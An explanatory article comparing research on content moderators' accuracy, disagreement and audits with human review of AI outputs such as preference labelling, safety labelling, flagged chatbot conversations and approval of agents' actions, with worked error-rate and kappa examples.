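# What content moderation research predicts about human review of AI outputs at scale

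## What do content moderators do, and where do people now review AI outputs?

Content moderation is the work of deciding whether posts, pictures and videos uploaded to an online platform break its rules, and what to do with those that do. Software does much of the sorting, and people handle many of the cases it cannot settle. On the largest platforms, most of these people work for contractors. For more than a decade, researchers have studied how often moderators make wrong decisions, how often two moderators disagree, how speed targets affect their judgment and how the material affects their health.

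AI companies now also depend on similar work. Reviewers judge which of two chatbot answers is better, whether an answer is dangerous, whether a suspicious conversation shows real misuse, and whether a software agent may run a command it has proposed. Researchers have studied these reviewers for less time than they have studied moderators. Research on moderators can fill part of the gap, but only to the extent that the jobs are similar, which varies.

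### How moderation became an industry

In the early years of the internet, volunteers helped oversee chat rooms by reporting offensive messages. Moderation at social media companies also started small. Barrett (2020), in *Who Moderates the Social Media Giants?*, describes how Dave Willner arrived at Facebook in 2008 and in his second year joined a team of 12 moderators with a single page of rules. "We were supposed to delete things like Hitler and naked people," he recalls. Most users were students or recent graduates, as were most of the moderators, who mostly understood the content they reviewed. Willner later replaced the page with a 15,000-word document, whose rules were concrete enough for people without legal training to apply consistently. That document remains the basis of Facebook's public Community Standards.

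By 2010 Facebook's in-house team could no longer keep up with user reports, and the company turned to outsourcing firms, which employ moderators on a technology company's behalf. Willner describes the move as a business decision about cost and flexibility. Facebook had about 1,000 moderators in 2013, 4,500 in 2016 and 15,000 in 2020. By then, firms such as Accenture, Genpact and Majorel were running more than 20 sites for it. Much of the work went to countries such as Kenya and the Philippines, but Stenzel, Mosene and Efferenn point out in *Inside content moderation* that the guidelines and algorithms came largely from the Global North.

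The workers stayed out of sight, many of them in secure offices and under non-disclosure agreements. Sarah T. Roberts, an information scholar at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), was among the first academics to study them. According to UCLA, she coined the term "commercial content moderation" in 2010 to

 describe their work. Her book *Behind the Screen* (2019) is based on interviews with workers from Silicon Valley to the Philippines, according to the Social Science Research Council. "Commercial" separates paid moderators from volunteers, such as those who moderate discussion groups on Reddit. Volunteers often belong to the community and answer to its members, while commercial moderators typically work through a queue and never deal with users. *The Psychological Well-Being of Content Moderators* (Steiger, Bharucha and colleagues, 2021) puts the commercial workforce at an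 estimated 100,000 people.

Some of these workforces are now shrinking. TikTok reported 3,738 moderators for the European Union in the first half of 2026, down from 6,354 in October 2024, according to Social Media Today. Hutchinson (2026) reports that Meta plans to replace 90% of its content review staff with AI.

### One post, from flag to audit

Suppose a Facebook user greets a friend with a word that many people use as a racial slur. Facebook bans attacks on people for their race, but the same word can be an insult from one speaker and a form of self-empowerment from another. (The example comes from Meta's *How review teams work*.)

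The comment enters the system when another user reports it or when a classifier, a program trained to recognise likely violations, flags it. Barrett reports that in 2020 users and software together flagged more than three million Facebook items a day. According to Meta's *How We Review Content* (2020), software may remove a post by itself when a violation is nearly certain, and people review less certain cases.

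The greeting is a doubtful case, so it joins a queue. Meta ranks items in the queue by how much harm they could do, how fast people are sharing them and how likely they are to break a rule, rather than by order of arrival. Some posts also need a reviewer who speaks the language. If someone in the Philippines reports a Tagalog post in the middle of the night, Meta sends it to a Tagalog speaker who is at work at that hour, whatever their time zone, while a nude photograph can go to a reviewer almost anywhere.

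A moderator then opens the item. Christopher Gray, who moderated Facebook posts in Dublin for the outsourcing firm CPL, told Barrett that he could click "ignore", "delete" or "disturbing", which covered the post with a warning. His team leaders expected him to average 30 to 60 seconds per item, or 600 to 800 items a shift, though Facebook says its contractors enforce no quotas. A moderator who cannot decide may escalate the case to someone with more expertise.

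If the moderator deletes the greeting, its author can appeal. The European Union's law on online platforms, the Digital Services Act, guarantees that right. It also requires platforms to file a "statement of reasons" for each moderation action that affects a user. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected 630 million of these statements from eight platforms for the second half of 2025, covering both automated and human decisions. Users have appealed 165 million decisions through the platforms' own channels since the law began to apply, according to the European Commission. They can also appeal to an outside body such as Appeals Centre Europe, which will examine decisions by six platforms (*Transparency Report May 2026*, 2026).

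Most decisions are never appealed, so the company also checks its moderators' accuracy through quality audits, in which a second person reviews a sample of decisions. TSPA's *Content Moderation Quality Assurance*, a guide from a professional association in this field, describes two further checks. Managers can slip items with known answers into the ordinary queue, provided that the planted items look exactly like the rest. They can also study appeals, which takes little extra work because somebody has to judge them anyway, but appeals over-represent the decisions that users care enough to contest. Meta's *Helping reviewers make the right calls* treats audits partly as a way to find the gaps in policy that lead two reviewers to decide the same post differently.

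Auditors at Facebook's contractors gave each moderator an accuracy score. Facebook generally set its moderation sites a goal of 98%, Barrett reports, and moderators lost points for choosing the wrong reason from a long menu even when their decision about the post was right. Gray and another Dublin moderator say they lost their jobs because their scores had slipped to the mid-90s. Yet the auditor's judgment was sometimes just another opinion. Gray once deleted a picture of a limp baby with an adult's foot on its chest because he thought it showed a violent death. The auditor found too little evidence that the baby was dead. After a long argument, the auditor still disagreed, so the picture was restored and Gray was charged with an error.

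A decision also has an afterlife. Meta uses reviewers' decisions as training data for its software, so a moderator's mistake can outlast the post.

### How to count errors

In Gray's dispute, the auditor's ruling served as the reference answer, the judgment that counts as correct when someone scores a reviewer. All the usual measures of error require a reference answer. For example, an auditor might rule on 1,000 posts and find 20 that break the rules. Prevalence, the share of all items that are violations, is then 2%. A moderator reviews the same posts and flags 25, including 15 of the auditor's 20.

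Recall is the share of actual violations that the moderator flagged, here 15 out of 20, or 75%. Precision is the share of flagged posts that were violations, here 15 out of 25, or 60%. The other 10 flagged posts were acceptable, so they are false positives. The five violations the moderator missed are false negatives.

Overall, the moderator agreed with the auditor on 985 posts, an accuracy of 98.5%. A moderator who approved every post without reading it would score 98%, which is exactly Facebook's goal. That moderator would score lower in a real audit, because moderators mostly see posts that somebody has already flagged, and violations are more common among those. Still, an accuracy figure means little unless the reader also knows the prevalence of violations.

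Platforms use "prevalence" in another sense. In Meta's *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation* (2019), it means how likely people are to see violating content, so a viral video counts for far more than a post that nobody opens. Facebook's estimates for early 2020, which Barrett reproduces, put the upper limit on prevalence at five to eight views in every 10,000 for six kinds of banned content, including terrorist propaganda and graphic violence.

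Reference answers can come from a group of labellers instead of a single auditor. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, used the majority vote of its German-speaking labellers. An expert then labelled 120 of the items without seeing the crowd's answers, to check whether the majority was reliable enough to use as the standard.

### Four places where people judge AI outputs

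Preference labelling is part of training chatbots. A person reads a prompt and two answers from a model, then picks the better answer. That choice is a preference label. Developers use many such labels to train a second model, the reward model, to score answers the way people would. They then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes what its designers must first decide, including who should label, by what criteria, and whether to average out disagreements or preserve them. They must also decide how to validate the labels, for instance by checking whether labellers agree with each other or with the designers' own "gold" labels.

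For *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026), 32 trained annotators compared pairs of chatbot answers for helpfulness, harmlessness or both, with 100 comparisons per person on each standard. When the answers are long, a single comparison can take minutes. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), people received a deliberately difficult question, a source document and two long answers. Simply choosing between the two answers took 419 seconds, or about seven minutes. For *JudgmentBench* (2026), 51 lawyers scored and compared outputs on 30 tasks and were advised to spend no more than 20 minutes on each evaluation. They logged about 242 hours over some 3,000 evaluations, or just under five minutes each.

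Safety labelling looks more like moderation. The labeller reads a prompt or an answer and decides whether it breaks the developer's policy on topics such as weapons or self-harm. Developers use the labels to teach a model what to refuse, or to train classifiers that block bad requests. Safety labelling goes along with red teaming, in which people try to make a system produce harmful output so they can find its faults before others do. Unlike a moderator, who only reads or watches what others have made, a red-teamer has to think up the harmful request as well as read the reply.

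After releasing a chatbot, its developer can use classifiers to flag conversations for staff to read. A conversation might be flagged because the user seems to be planning an attack or is asking for malicious code step by step. The reviewer may warn the user, close the account or conclude that nothing was wrong. This is effectively content moderation, but chatbot users, unlike people who post publicly, usually don't expect an audience. Conversations may also run to hundreds of messages, and a user who seems to be planning a poisoning may be writing a novel.

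The last kind of review concerns actions. An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by operating a computer, may stop for permission before it deletes files, sends an email or runs a command. Programmers likewise read AI-written code before adding it to a product. The person approving an agent's action is often the one who assigned the task and wants it finished. That person may not have been hired as a reviewer, and there may be no auditor checking past approvals.

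### How far the jobs resemble each other

In the table below, the preference-labelling times come from studies, and the moderation time comes from one former worker. Entries without a named source are judgments based on the nature of the task, not measurements.

| Kind of review | Time per item | Prevalence of violations | Reference answer | Expertise | Disturbing material |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
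| Content moderation | 30 to 60 seconds, by Gray's account in Barrett | Very low across a platform, higher in the queue | Yes, an auditor's, though open to dispute | Written rules, language, local culture | Frequent in some queues |
| Preference labelling | 419 seconds in CH-Wang and colleagues; about five minutes in *JudgmentBench* | Does not apply: every item calls for a choice | Often none; agreement or designers' labels stand in | From general readers to lawyers | Usually little, more in harmlessness comparisons |
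| Safety labelling and red teaming | Short for a label, long for a sustained attack on a model | As high as the developer chooses to make it | Yes for clear policy breaches, weak at the borders | Policy; specialist knowledge for fields such as biology | Frequent, and partly of the reviewer's own making |
| Flagged conversations | Grows with the conversation | Low overall, higher after flagging | Possible through audit, but the user's intent may stay unknown | Policy, language, signs of misuse | Frequent in some categories, mostly as text |
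| Agents' actions and AI-written code | Seconds for a command, far longer for a large code change | Low when the agent is reliable | Partial: tests expose some faults, others surface later | High: the reviewer must understand the system | Rare |

Reviewing flagged conversations is the most like moderation in nearly every column of the table, so findings on moderators' accuracy, disagreements and health should apply there with the least adjustment. Much of this research should also apply to safety labelling, except for findings that depend on violations being rare. A developer chooses what goes into a batch for labelling and can fill it with violations, so a safety labeller need not search through hundreds of good items to find one bad one.

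Preference labelling is a worse match. Labellers aren't looking for violations, so recall and precision don't apply, and there would often be no reference answer for calculating a score like Facebook's 98%. Research on why moderators disagree should still be useful, since both jobs involve applying a loose standard to ambiguous text. But a shared bias can have wider effects in labelling. Moderators who misread a dialect take down posts in that dialect, whereas labellers who all favour confident-sounding answers can, through the reward model, shift the tone of everything the chatbot writes. Findings about quotas and outsourcing depend more on the employer than on the task, so they should apply wherever an AI company buys labels from a contractor under similar terms.

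Studies of rare events are highly relevant to approving agents' actions, because someone who has approved two hundred harmless commands still has to notice the one that wipes a disk. Studies of trauma have little relevance here. Content moderation is a poor comparison when the review requires expertise. Gray's training for Facebook consisted of eight days of slides, which was inadequate even for reviewing pornography and violence. Nobody learns in eight days to find a subtle flaw in an unfamiliar program, and evidence about people who apply written rules to posts cannot show how often a skilled programmer would miss one.

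## How accurate are human reviewers at scale?

The best-known figure on moderators' accuracy comes from a November 2018 note by Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive. A Facebook employee later emailed the note to Dutch officials (Dutch Ministry of Health, 2020). In it, Zuckerberg conceded that the company's reviewers got more than one in ten decisions wrong, depending on the type of content. He attributed most of the mistakes to rules that call for nuance. For example, reviewers must distinguish someone condemning a racial slur from someone using it as an attack, or a real gun for sale from a paintball gun. He did not say who had checked the reviewers' decisions.

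Barrett reasoned that if moderators review three million posts a day, a 10% error rate implies 300,000 mistakes a day. But three million was the number of items that users and software flagged each day, and moderators may not have reviewed them all. Zuckerberg's note puts the number reviewed at more than two million, which would mean about 200,000 mistakes. Barrett also applied a 2018 error rate to a 2020 workload and to every kind of post, although Zuckerberg had said that the rate varied. If only the harder categories exceeded one in ten, the average could have been well below that. So 300,000 is a reasonable guess at the scale of the problem, but nobody counted those mistakes. The figure also combines posts that moderators wrongly removed with posts that they wrongly left up.

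Zuckerberg's rate is hard to reconcile with the audit scores at Facebook's contractors, where even scores in the mid-90s counted as too low. The two checks probably covered different posts or treated different people's judgment as correct.

### One in ten, or one in a thousand

In January 2025 Meta, Facebook's parent company, estimated that one to two of every ten removals in December 2024 were mistakes, an estimate repeated in its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025). Although this figure sounds similar to Zuckerberg's, it covers only removals, by both people and software, while his covers all decisions by human reviewers, including decisions to leave a post up. A moderator who wrongly leaves up a death threat adds to Zuckerberg's error rate but doesn't affect Meta's.

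Later that year, Meta reported in *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) that about one removal in ten was wrong and that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content. The first figure is a share of removals, while the second is a share of all posts, including those no reviewer looked at. Meta removes less than 1% of what people post, so out of a million posts it might remove 10,000. If a tenth of those removals are mistakes, the 1,000 mistakes are 10% of removals but 0.1% of posts.

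Both numbers can be correct, but the 0.1% is a very poor measure of review quality. Even if half of all removals were mistakes, Meta could report that it had wrongly removed less than 0.5% of content.

Meta also makes far more decisions than its moderators do. It told the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews its decisions, that it was making about 100 million enforcement attempts a day. The board calculated that even 99% accuracy would leave a million mistakes a day. Facebook's 15,000 moderators can't have made most of those 100 million attempts, because they would get through only 12 million items at 800 each per shift, the top of the range that Christopher Gray described.

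Meta's *Precision* (2025) describes how the company estimates the share of removals that were correct. People re-examine a sample of removed posts and decide whether each one broke the rules. Meta then gives a range that accounts for sampling error but not for mistakes in labeling the sample, which it acknowledges occur. It may assign a second person to check a label and a third to settle disagreements. This helps when one person slips, but not when two people misread a rule in the same way. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts precision at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of June 2026.

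Meta also says in its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) that it has cut mistakes in the United States by more than 75% since it began trying to reduce wrongful removals. Better judgment may not be the reason, because in January 2025 the company began to rely more on user reports before acting against less severe violations. A company that removes half as many posts will make roughly half as many wrongful removals, even if its reviewers are no more accurate. Meta responds that the prevalence of violating content stayed low in most categories, so it wasn't simply letting more through, but prevalence estimates also depend on human reviewers.

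### How better training raised the measured prevalence of nudity

Meta measures prevalence by having reviewers label a sample of the content that people saw. In its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the measured prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose by about half in the last quarter of 2025, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta says that prevalence only "appeared to increase" because it had improved reviewers' training and changed their workflow, which altered how they labelled the sample. If the new figure is closer to the truth, the old one missed about a third of the nudity and sexual activity.

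Because violations are so rare, small changes in labelling can have a large effect on the measured rate. If the real figure had stayed at 0.065% and reviewers caught every violation, the reading would still rise to 0.10% if they started mislabelling just 35 of every 100,000 acceptable items.

Meta attributes other changes in its figures to different causes. It says the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook fell from 0.19–0.20% to 0.15–0.16% in the same quarter because of adjustments to detection software. By the second quarter of 2026, prevalence was back at 0.20–0.21%, which Meta attributes to real-world events. An outsider with only the numbers couldn't tell which changes came from the platform and which came from the reviewers. The 2026 figure is also harder to interpret because Meta had announced that March that its next reports would reflect the use of AI tools in measuring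 prevalence.

Facebook's engineers had worked on this problem years earlier. *CLARA* (Nguyen, Shi and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that simultaneously estimates the prevalence of violations, each reviewer's pattern of mistakes and the likely correct label for each item. It can do this because several reviewers label the same items. If one of them often approves pictures that the others call nudity, the system estimates that this reviewer has low recall and gives their approvals less weight. Nguyen and colleagues found that the prevalence estimate was robust to changes in reviewer quality.

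The method infers the right answer largely from reviewers' labels, so if new training changes everyone's labels at once, the system could register this as a change in the posts. This weakness matters for the Instagram case. Facebook (2020) also acknowledged that reviewers' mistakes often correlate with an item's difficulty, and that the system did not yet fully account for this. Several reviewers are most likely to be wrong together on hard items.

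### What happens when the auditor is wrong

TSPA distinguishes four kinds of error that a quality audit may find: false positives, false negatives, a wrong action or policy citation, and a technical fault that spoils a correct decision. A single accuracy score can hide these differences. Companies often weight their audit samples towards areas of concern, so a moderator's raw score may be lower than their accuracy on ordinary work.

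The score also depends on the auditor's accuracy. Suppose a moderator and an auditor each make the right yes-or-no decision 95% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will both be right on 90.25% of posts (0.95 × 0.95) and both be wrong on 0.25% (0.05 × 0.05), so they will agree on 90.5%, which becomes the moderator's score. The moderator's apparent error rate is then 9.5%, nearly double the true rate of 5%. Even a perfect moderator would score only 95% with this auditor and miss Facebook's 98% goal.

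Shared mistakes have the opposite effect. If the moderator and the auditor learned the same wrong interpretation of a rule from the same slides, they will agree on every post it affects, and their errors won't show up in the audit. An audit can therefore make moderators look worse or better than they are, and the score alone doesn't show which.

Three Google employees have suggested ways to find such problems. Yang, Smart and Theron (2023), in *Statistical Methods for Auditing the Quality of Manual Content Reviews*, start with the questions that reviewers have to answer. They measure agreement on each question with Fleiss' kappa, a statistic that corrects for chance:

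κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. In the paper's example, three reviewers apply nine questions to 1,528 products. Kappa is 0.65 for one question and 0.09 for another. When reviewers agree on most questions but not on one, that question may well be badly worded, and marking down individual reviewers won't fix the wording. The data are synthetic, so these values illustrate the method but don't measure the accuracy of Google's reviewers.

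Yang and colleagues also propose testing whether the error rates of different review teams differ by more than chance. This test still needs a reference answer. Another of their concerns is that a reviewer who can see an earlier decision may be influenced by it. The best way to find out is an experiment in which some reviewers see earlier decisions and others don't. Where that is impractical, they suggest comparing changes over time, a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose one team starts seeing earlier decisions and its measured error rate falls from 8% to 5%, while the rate falls from 8% to 7% in a team whose procedure stayed the same. The estimated effect is then a reduction of two percentage points, provided the two teams would otherwise have changed in the same way. But if the measured rate is just disagreement with the earlier reviewer, a fall might only mean that reviewers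 have become more deferential.

Appeals are a poor guide to the overall error rate because users choose which decisions to contest. According to eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*, independent dispute bodies in the EU reviewed more than 1,800 cases and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of those they resolved. That rate is not a reliable estimate for the millions of decisions that nobody contests.

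### What "accuracy" means under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation. This requirement doesn't cover human moderators, but defining accuracy poses the same problem for them.

Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, argue that "accuracy" in the law should mean precision and recall. Low precision means that a platform is suppressing legitimate speech, and low recall means that it is failing to protect people from illegal content. Ordinary accuracy can be high even when precision or recall is low. For example, they built a crude filter from ten keywords and ran it on 1.7 million comments from news sites, 5.9% of them toxic. The filter was nearly 95% accurate, although it found only a third of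 the toxic comments.

Since July 2025 a standard EU template has asked platforms for all three measures. Trujillo and colleagues collected the first results, which cover the second half of 2025. In the table below, the last column is a calculation from the other three. If *p* is the share of violations in the set of posts that a platform used for testing, then

1 − accuracy = *p* × [(1 − recall) + recall × (1 − precision) / precision]

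Solving for *p* gives the mix of posts that would produce the published figures, assuming the platform calculated them all on the same set.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | Under 1% |
| YouTube, excluding advertisements | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | About 1% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | About 75% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | About 96% |

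YouTube's system missed 9,985 of every 10,000 violations and was still 98.9% accurate. TikTok's system had far better recall but lower accuracy, apparently because its test set consisted almost entirely of violations. Accuracy is therefore not a sound basis for ranking these platforms. Snapchat's figures can't all come from one set of posts, since no mix of violating and non-violating posts would give 84% accuracy with 94% precision and 95% recall.

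Definitions may also explain a sudden drop in TikTok's reported accuracy rate, from 99.2% in the first half of 2025 (TikTok, 2025) to 91.8% in the second half (see table). A new way of calculating the rate seems more likely than such a rapid decline in quality.

The template also requires separate figures for each of the EU's 24 official languages. Trujillo and colleagues found that Facebook and Instagram covered all 24, while X covered seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube sorted their figures by country, which doesn't separate the languages in a multilingual country, and Pinterest provided neither breakdown. Even a complete set of the required figures couldn't show whether Maltese-speaking moderators make more mistakes than English-speaking ones, because the figures describe software.

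Companies publicly report recall less often than precision, partly because recall takes more work to measure. A company can estimate precision by checking only the posts it removed, but to estimate recall it must also look for violations among the posts it left up. Wei and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of the posts left up are violations, people would have to label about 96,000 randomly chosen ones to estimate that share to within a fifth of its value. Better sampling can reduce that number.

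Wei and colleagues used such sampling to estimate recall for personal attacks on six Reddit forums, based on comments from December 2022. Recall was at most 10% on a politics forum and at most 84% on a legal advice forum. These are upper limits because the researchers had to assume every comment the forums removed was a personal attack. The estimates cover volunteers and automated tools together, and include comments that no moderator opened. They therefore measure how well the whole system finds violations, and a person may be much better at recognising a violation on the screen.

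### Looking for rare failures in a million AI outputs

None of these figures comes from people reviewing AI outputs. Still, the arithmetic carries over wherever reviewers search for rare failures.

Suppose an AI system produces 1,000,000 outputs, of which 1,000 (0.1%) are bad. Reviewers read all of them, catching 900 of the bad outputs (90% recall) and wrongly flagging 49,950 of the good ones (5%). Precision is 900 out of 50,850, or less than 2%, so anyone who works through the flagged outputs will read about 55 good ones for each bad one. Overall, the reviewers are right 95% of the time, while someone who approved everything without looking would be right 99.9% of the time.

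The same reviewers would have much higher precision if software first picked out suspicious outputs. If 10% of the outputs in their queue were bad, their precision would be 67%, and if half were bad, it would be 95%. This is partly why Meta can report precision above 90% even though violations are so rare on its platforms. For the same reason, people who review flagged conversations should raise far fewer false alarms than people who read conversations at random. For the unfiltered million, reviewers with 90% recall would have to wrongly flag fewer than one good output in 1,000 to reach even 50% precision. That is a much lower error rate than the one Zuckerberg admitted to, though his figure included missed violations as well as false alarms.

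False alarms also distort estimates of how often an AI system fails. In the example, reviewers flag 5.1% of outputs, about 50 times the real failure rate. If the developer then halved the number of bad outputs to 500, reviewers would still flag 50,425 outputs, down from 50,850. A slight change in reviewers' training could easily hide that drop or turn it into a rise. Instagram's nudity figures suggest that this is a realistic worry.

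An ordinary audit would not fully solve the problem either. If auditors re-read all 50,850 flagged outputs and made mistakes at the same rates as the reviewers, but independently, they would confirm the flags on 810 bad outputs and about 2,500 good ones. The auditors would estimate precision at 6.5%, almost four times its real value, and three quarters of the failures they confirmed would actually be good outputs.

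An auditor can check a moderator's decision against a written rule, but judging whether an AI's long answer about drug interactions is dangerous may take a specialist, and a flaw in AI-written code may not surface for months. When there is no reference answer, developers commonly use the majority vote of several reviewers. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) questions this practice, using the example of a company that wants to test an AI moderator against human labels. A majority vote treats a comment that 60% of people consider a violation the same as one that 90% do, although missing the second seems worse.

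The paper recommends comparing the AI with one human rater at a time. If six of ten raters flag a comment and the AI doesn't, the AI gets credit for matching the other four. If nine flag it, the AI gets credit for matching only one. This measures the AI's agreement with human opinion more fairly, but it doesn't show who is right. When a question has a correct answer but no labels are known to be correct, the paper finds no theoretically justified best practice for scoring against human labels. For example, if six general readers believe a confident but false medical answer and four doctors reject it, a majority vote will count the doctors as wrong.

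## Why do reviewers disagree, and what does that do to AI training?

Some Reddit communities let anyone read their moderation logs, so outsiders can see how often one moderator overrules another. In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) collected five years of logs from 24 of these communities, covering 4.3 million decisions to approve or remove 3.7 million comments. They dropped everything after November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, in case language models had begun to change how moderators worked.

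Alipour and colleagues call a case disputed if at least two moderators, human or automated, took opposite actions on the same comment. They report that 13.5% of cases were disputed, but they calculated this by dividing 578,251 disputed cases by the number of actions, not the number of comments. If those cases are actions, at most 8% of comments were disputed, because every dispute takes at least two actions. If they are comments, the share is nearly 16%.

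Many of these disputes were between a bot and a person rather than between people. In 87% of them, a bot acted first and a human last, usually because a keyword filter had removed a harmless comment and a moderator restored it. One filter for transgender topics removed a comment because the letters "tren" appear in "entrenched". The paper also reports that 54% of disputes involved only humans, which is hard to reconcile with the 87%. Moderators also sometimes hide a whole thread and reinstate it later, which can look like a dispute over every comment in it.

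But more than four in five comments drew only one action, and nobody knows whether a second moderator would have agreed with it. The study therefore measures how often moderators overrule each other, which could be higher or lower than how often they would disagree if two of them judged every comment independently.

The kinds of cases moderators dispute are probably more informative than the overall rate. Moderators or bots had recorded a usable reason for 594,000 of the comments. Trolling accounted for almost 10% of disputed cases but only 5% of undisputed ones. Hate speech, harassment and brigading, in which a group from one subreddit disrupts another, were also more common among disputes. Formatting rules caused few disputes, probably because moderators can easily check a title's length but have to judge what a commenter meant to identify trolling. Staff who read flagged chatbot conversations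 also have to judge intent, so they probably disagree most about similar cases, though the Reddit data can't show how often.

When one human moderator reversed another's decision, the one who reversed it had been in the job 51 days longer on average. Alipour and colleagues interpret this as experts correcting less experienced moderators. It could also mean that senior moderators feel freer to overrule people. The study can't distinguish between these explanations because it treats the last action as correct.

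The researchers then had six language models decide 24,000 of these cases, half of them disputed. They scored the models by macro-F1, which combines precision and recall and gives approvals and removals equal weight. Random guessing would score about 0.5. The best model, Llama 70B, scored 0.61 on cases that humans had handled without dispute, 0.59 where humans had overruled a bot, and 0.51 on disputes between humans, which is about the same as chance.

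Alipour and colleagues suggest that better models may not solve this, because the disputed cases are inherently hard. But they measured difficulty by how well a model could predict the final decision from the comment's text alone. The six models were also given the community's rules, but not the rest of the conversation. A comment that is impossible to judge on its own can be easy for someone who has read the thread. The models, which included GPT-5 Mini, were also much weaker than the best ones available in late 2026.

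All 24 subreddits had chosen to publish their logs, and most of them, such as r/conspiracy and r/socialism, dealt with politics or other controversial subjects. Their moderators were volunteers. One in seven is therefore not a good estimate for Reddit as a whole, and it is an even worse one for paid moderators who apply a company's policy.

### Slips, unclear rules, missing context and different values

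Two people can judge the same item differently for at least four reasons. One may have misread it or clicked the wrong button. The rule may be unclear, as with a ban on "trolling" that doesn't define the word. One may lack context, such as the rest of the thread or the local meaning of a slang term. Or they may both understand the item and the rule but still disagree because they have different values or backgrounds.

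Each of these causes calls for a different response. A reviewer who slipped will usually correct the mistake on a second look. Rewriting a rule helps if the rule was unclear, and showing reviewers the whole conversation helps if context was missing. None of these steps would settle a disagreement about how offensive a racist joke is.

In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) studied that last kind of disagreement. They asked 641 people in the United States to rate how offensive and how racist 15 posts were. Five of the posts were anti-Black, five contained swearing, and five were harmless posts in African American English, a dialect that moderation software often mistakes for abuse. Participants then answered questions about their politics, their attitude to free speech and their beliefs about race.

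People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs found the anti-Black posts less racist. The correlation was −0.57, so the scale accounts for about a third of the variation in people's ratings. More conservative participants also rated these posts as less racist (−0.44), and they were more likely to see the posts in African American English as toxic. Race made less difference. Black participants rated the anti-Black posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness, compared with 3.59 among white participants, a gap equivalent to a correlation of about 0.1.

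In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six people per post, as in an ordinary labelling project. Sap and colleagues again found that people with more racist beliefs rated anti-Black posts as less offensive and less racist, though not every association from the first, smaller set of posts held up. Both studies asked for participants' own opinions and gave them no definition of toxicity. Moderators with a written rule would probably disagree less, but they would still have to decide whether a remark counts as an attack. If an audit scores them on matching the auditor, they may only learn to hide their differences.

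### When 94% agreement is poor

Two moderators can make the same decision on most posts but disagree on most of the posts that either of them removes. Suppose each removes 5% of posts and they make the same decision on 94%. Out of 1,000 posts, each removes 50, and they disagree on 60. So both remove the same 20 posts, and each removes another 30 that the other approves. They agree on only a quarter of the 80 posts that at least one of them removes.

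Most of their agreement is about posts that almost anyone would approve. If they had removed 5% of posts at random, they would have agreed on 90.5% of them (0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95). Cohen's kappa corrects for this in the same way as the Fleiss' kappa that Google's employees used, but for two reviewers:

κ = (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.37

If the moderators had each removed half the posts, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same 94% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.88.

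But a low kappa doesn't necessarily mean the reviewers are bad. Suppose two reviewers each catch 90% of violations and wrongly flag 1% of acceptable items, and their mistakes are unrelated. The table shows what happens when the same two people work on different batches.

| Share of violations in the batch | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 0.80 |
| 1% | 98% | 0.42 |

Their kappa falls by almost half even though their skill has not changed. A developer who puts many violations in a safety-labelling batch should therefore expect a higher kappa than a platform gets from a random sample of posts, even with identical reviewers.

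### How often preference labellers agree

Agreement is easier to interpret when people choose the better of two chatbot answers, because two labellers who guess will agree half the time if the order of the answers is random.

Now suppose that one answer in each pair is better and that each labeller picks it 85% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, two labellers will agree on 74.5% of pairs (0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15). OpenAI reported similar rates in 2022 for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The people whose labels trained the model agreed with each other about 73% of the time, and a separate group who had not supplied training data agreed about 77% of the time.

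An agreement rate of 73% could mean that each labeller was right about 84% of the time, or that nobody made any mistakes and 84% of labellers like short answers while 16% like long ones. To tell which, a developer would have to show the same people the same pairs again, or check whether particular labellers consistently go against the majority.

Agreement also depends on how close the two options are. In *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models* (2026), groups of three graduate students compared pairs of research proposals. When a specially trained model's proposals were paired with those of a model that had only been prompted, all three students agreed on 27% to 32% of pairs, depending on the quality they were judging. When the trained model's proposals were paired with ones based on published papers, all three agreed on only 5% to 12%. Three people choosing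 at random between "first", "second" and "tie" would all agree 11% of the time.

As models improve, more comparisons will be between two good answers, and labels for those pairs will be noisier even if the labellers are just as careful. So low agreement in a new dataset doesn't necessarily mean that its labellers are worse than OpenAI's were in 2022.

### Ten safety researchers and 135 proposals

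Experts can disagree too. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) recruited ten AI safety researchers to judge research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Four researchers scored each of 135 proposals from 1 to 5, first alone and then after discussing it with a partner. Working alone, two researchers preferred the same proposal 53% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed.

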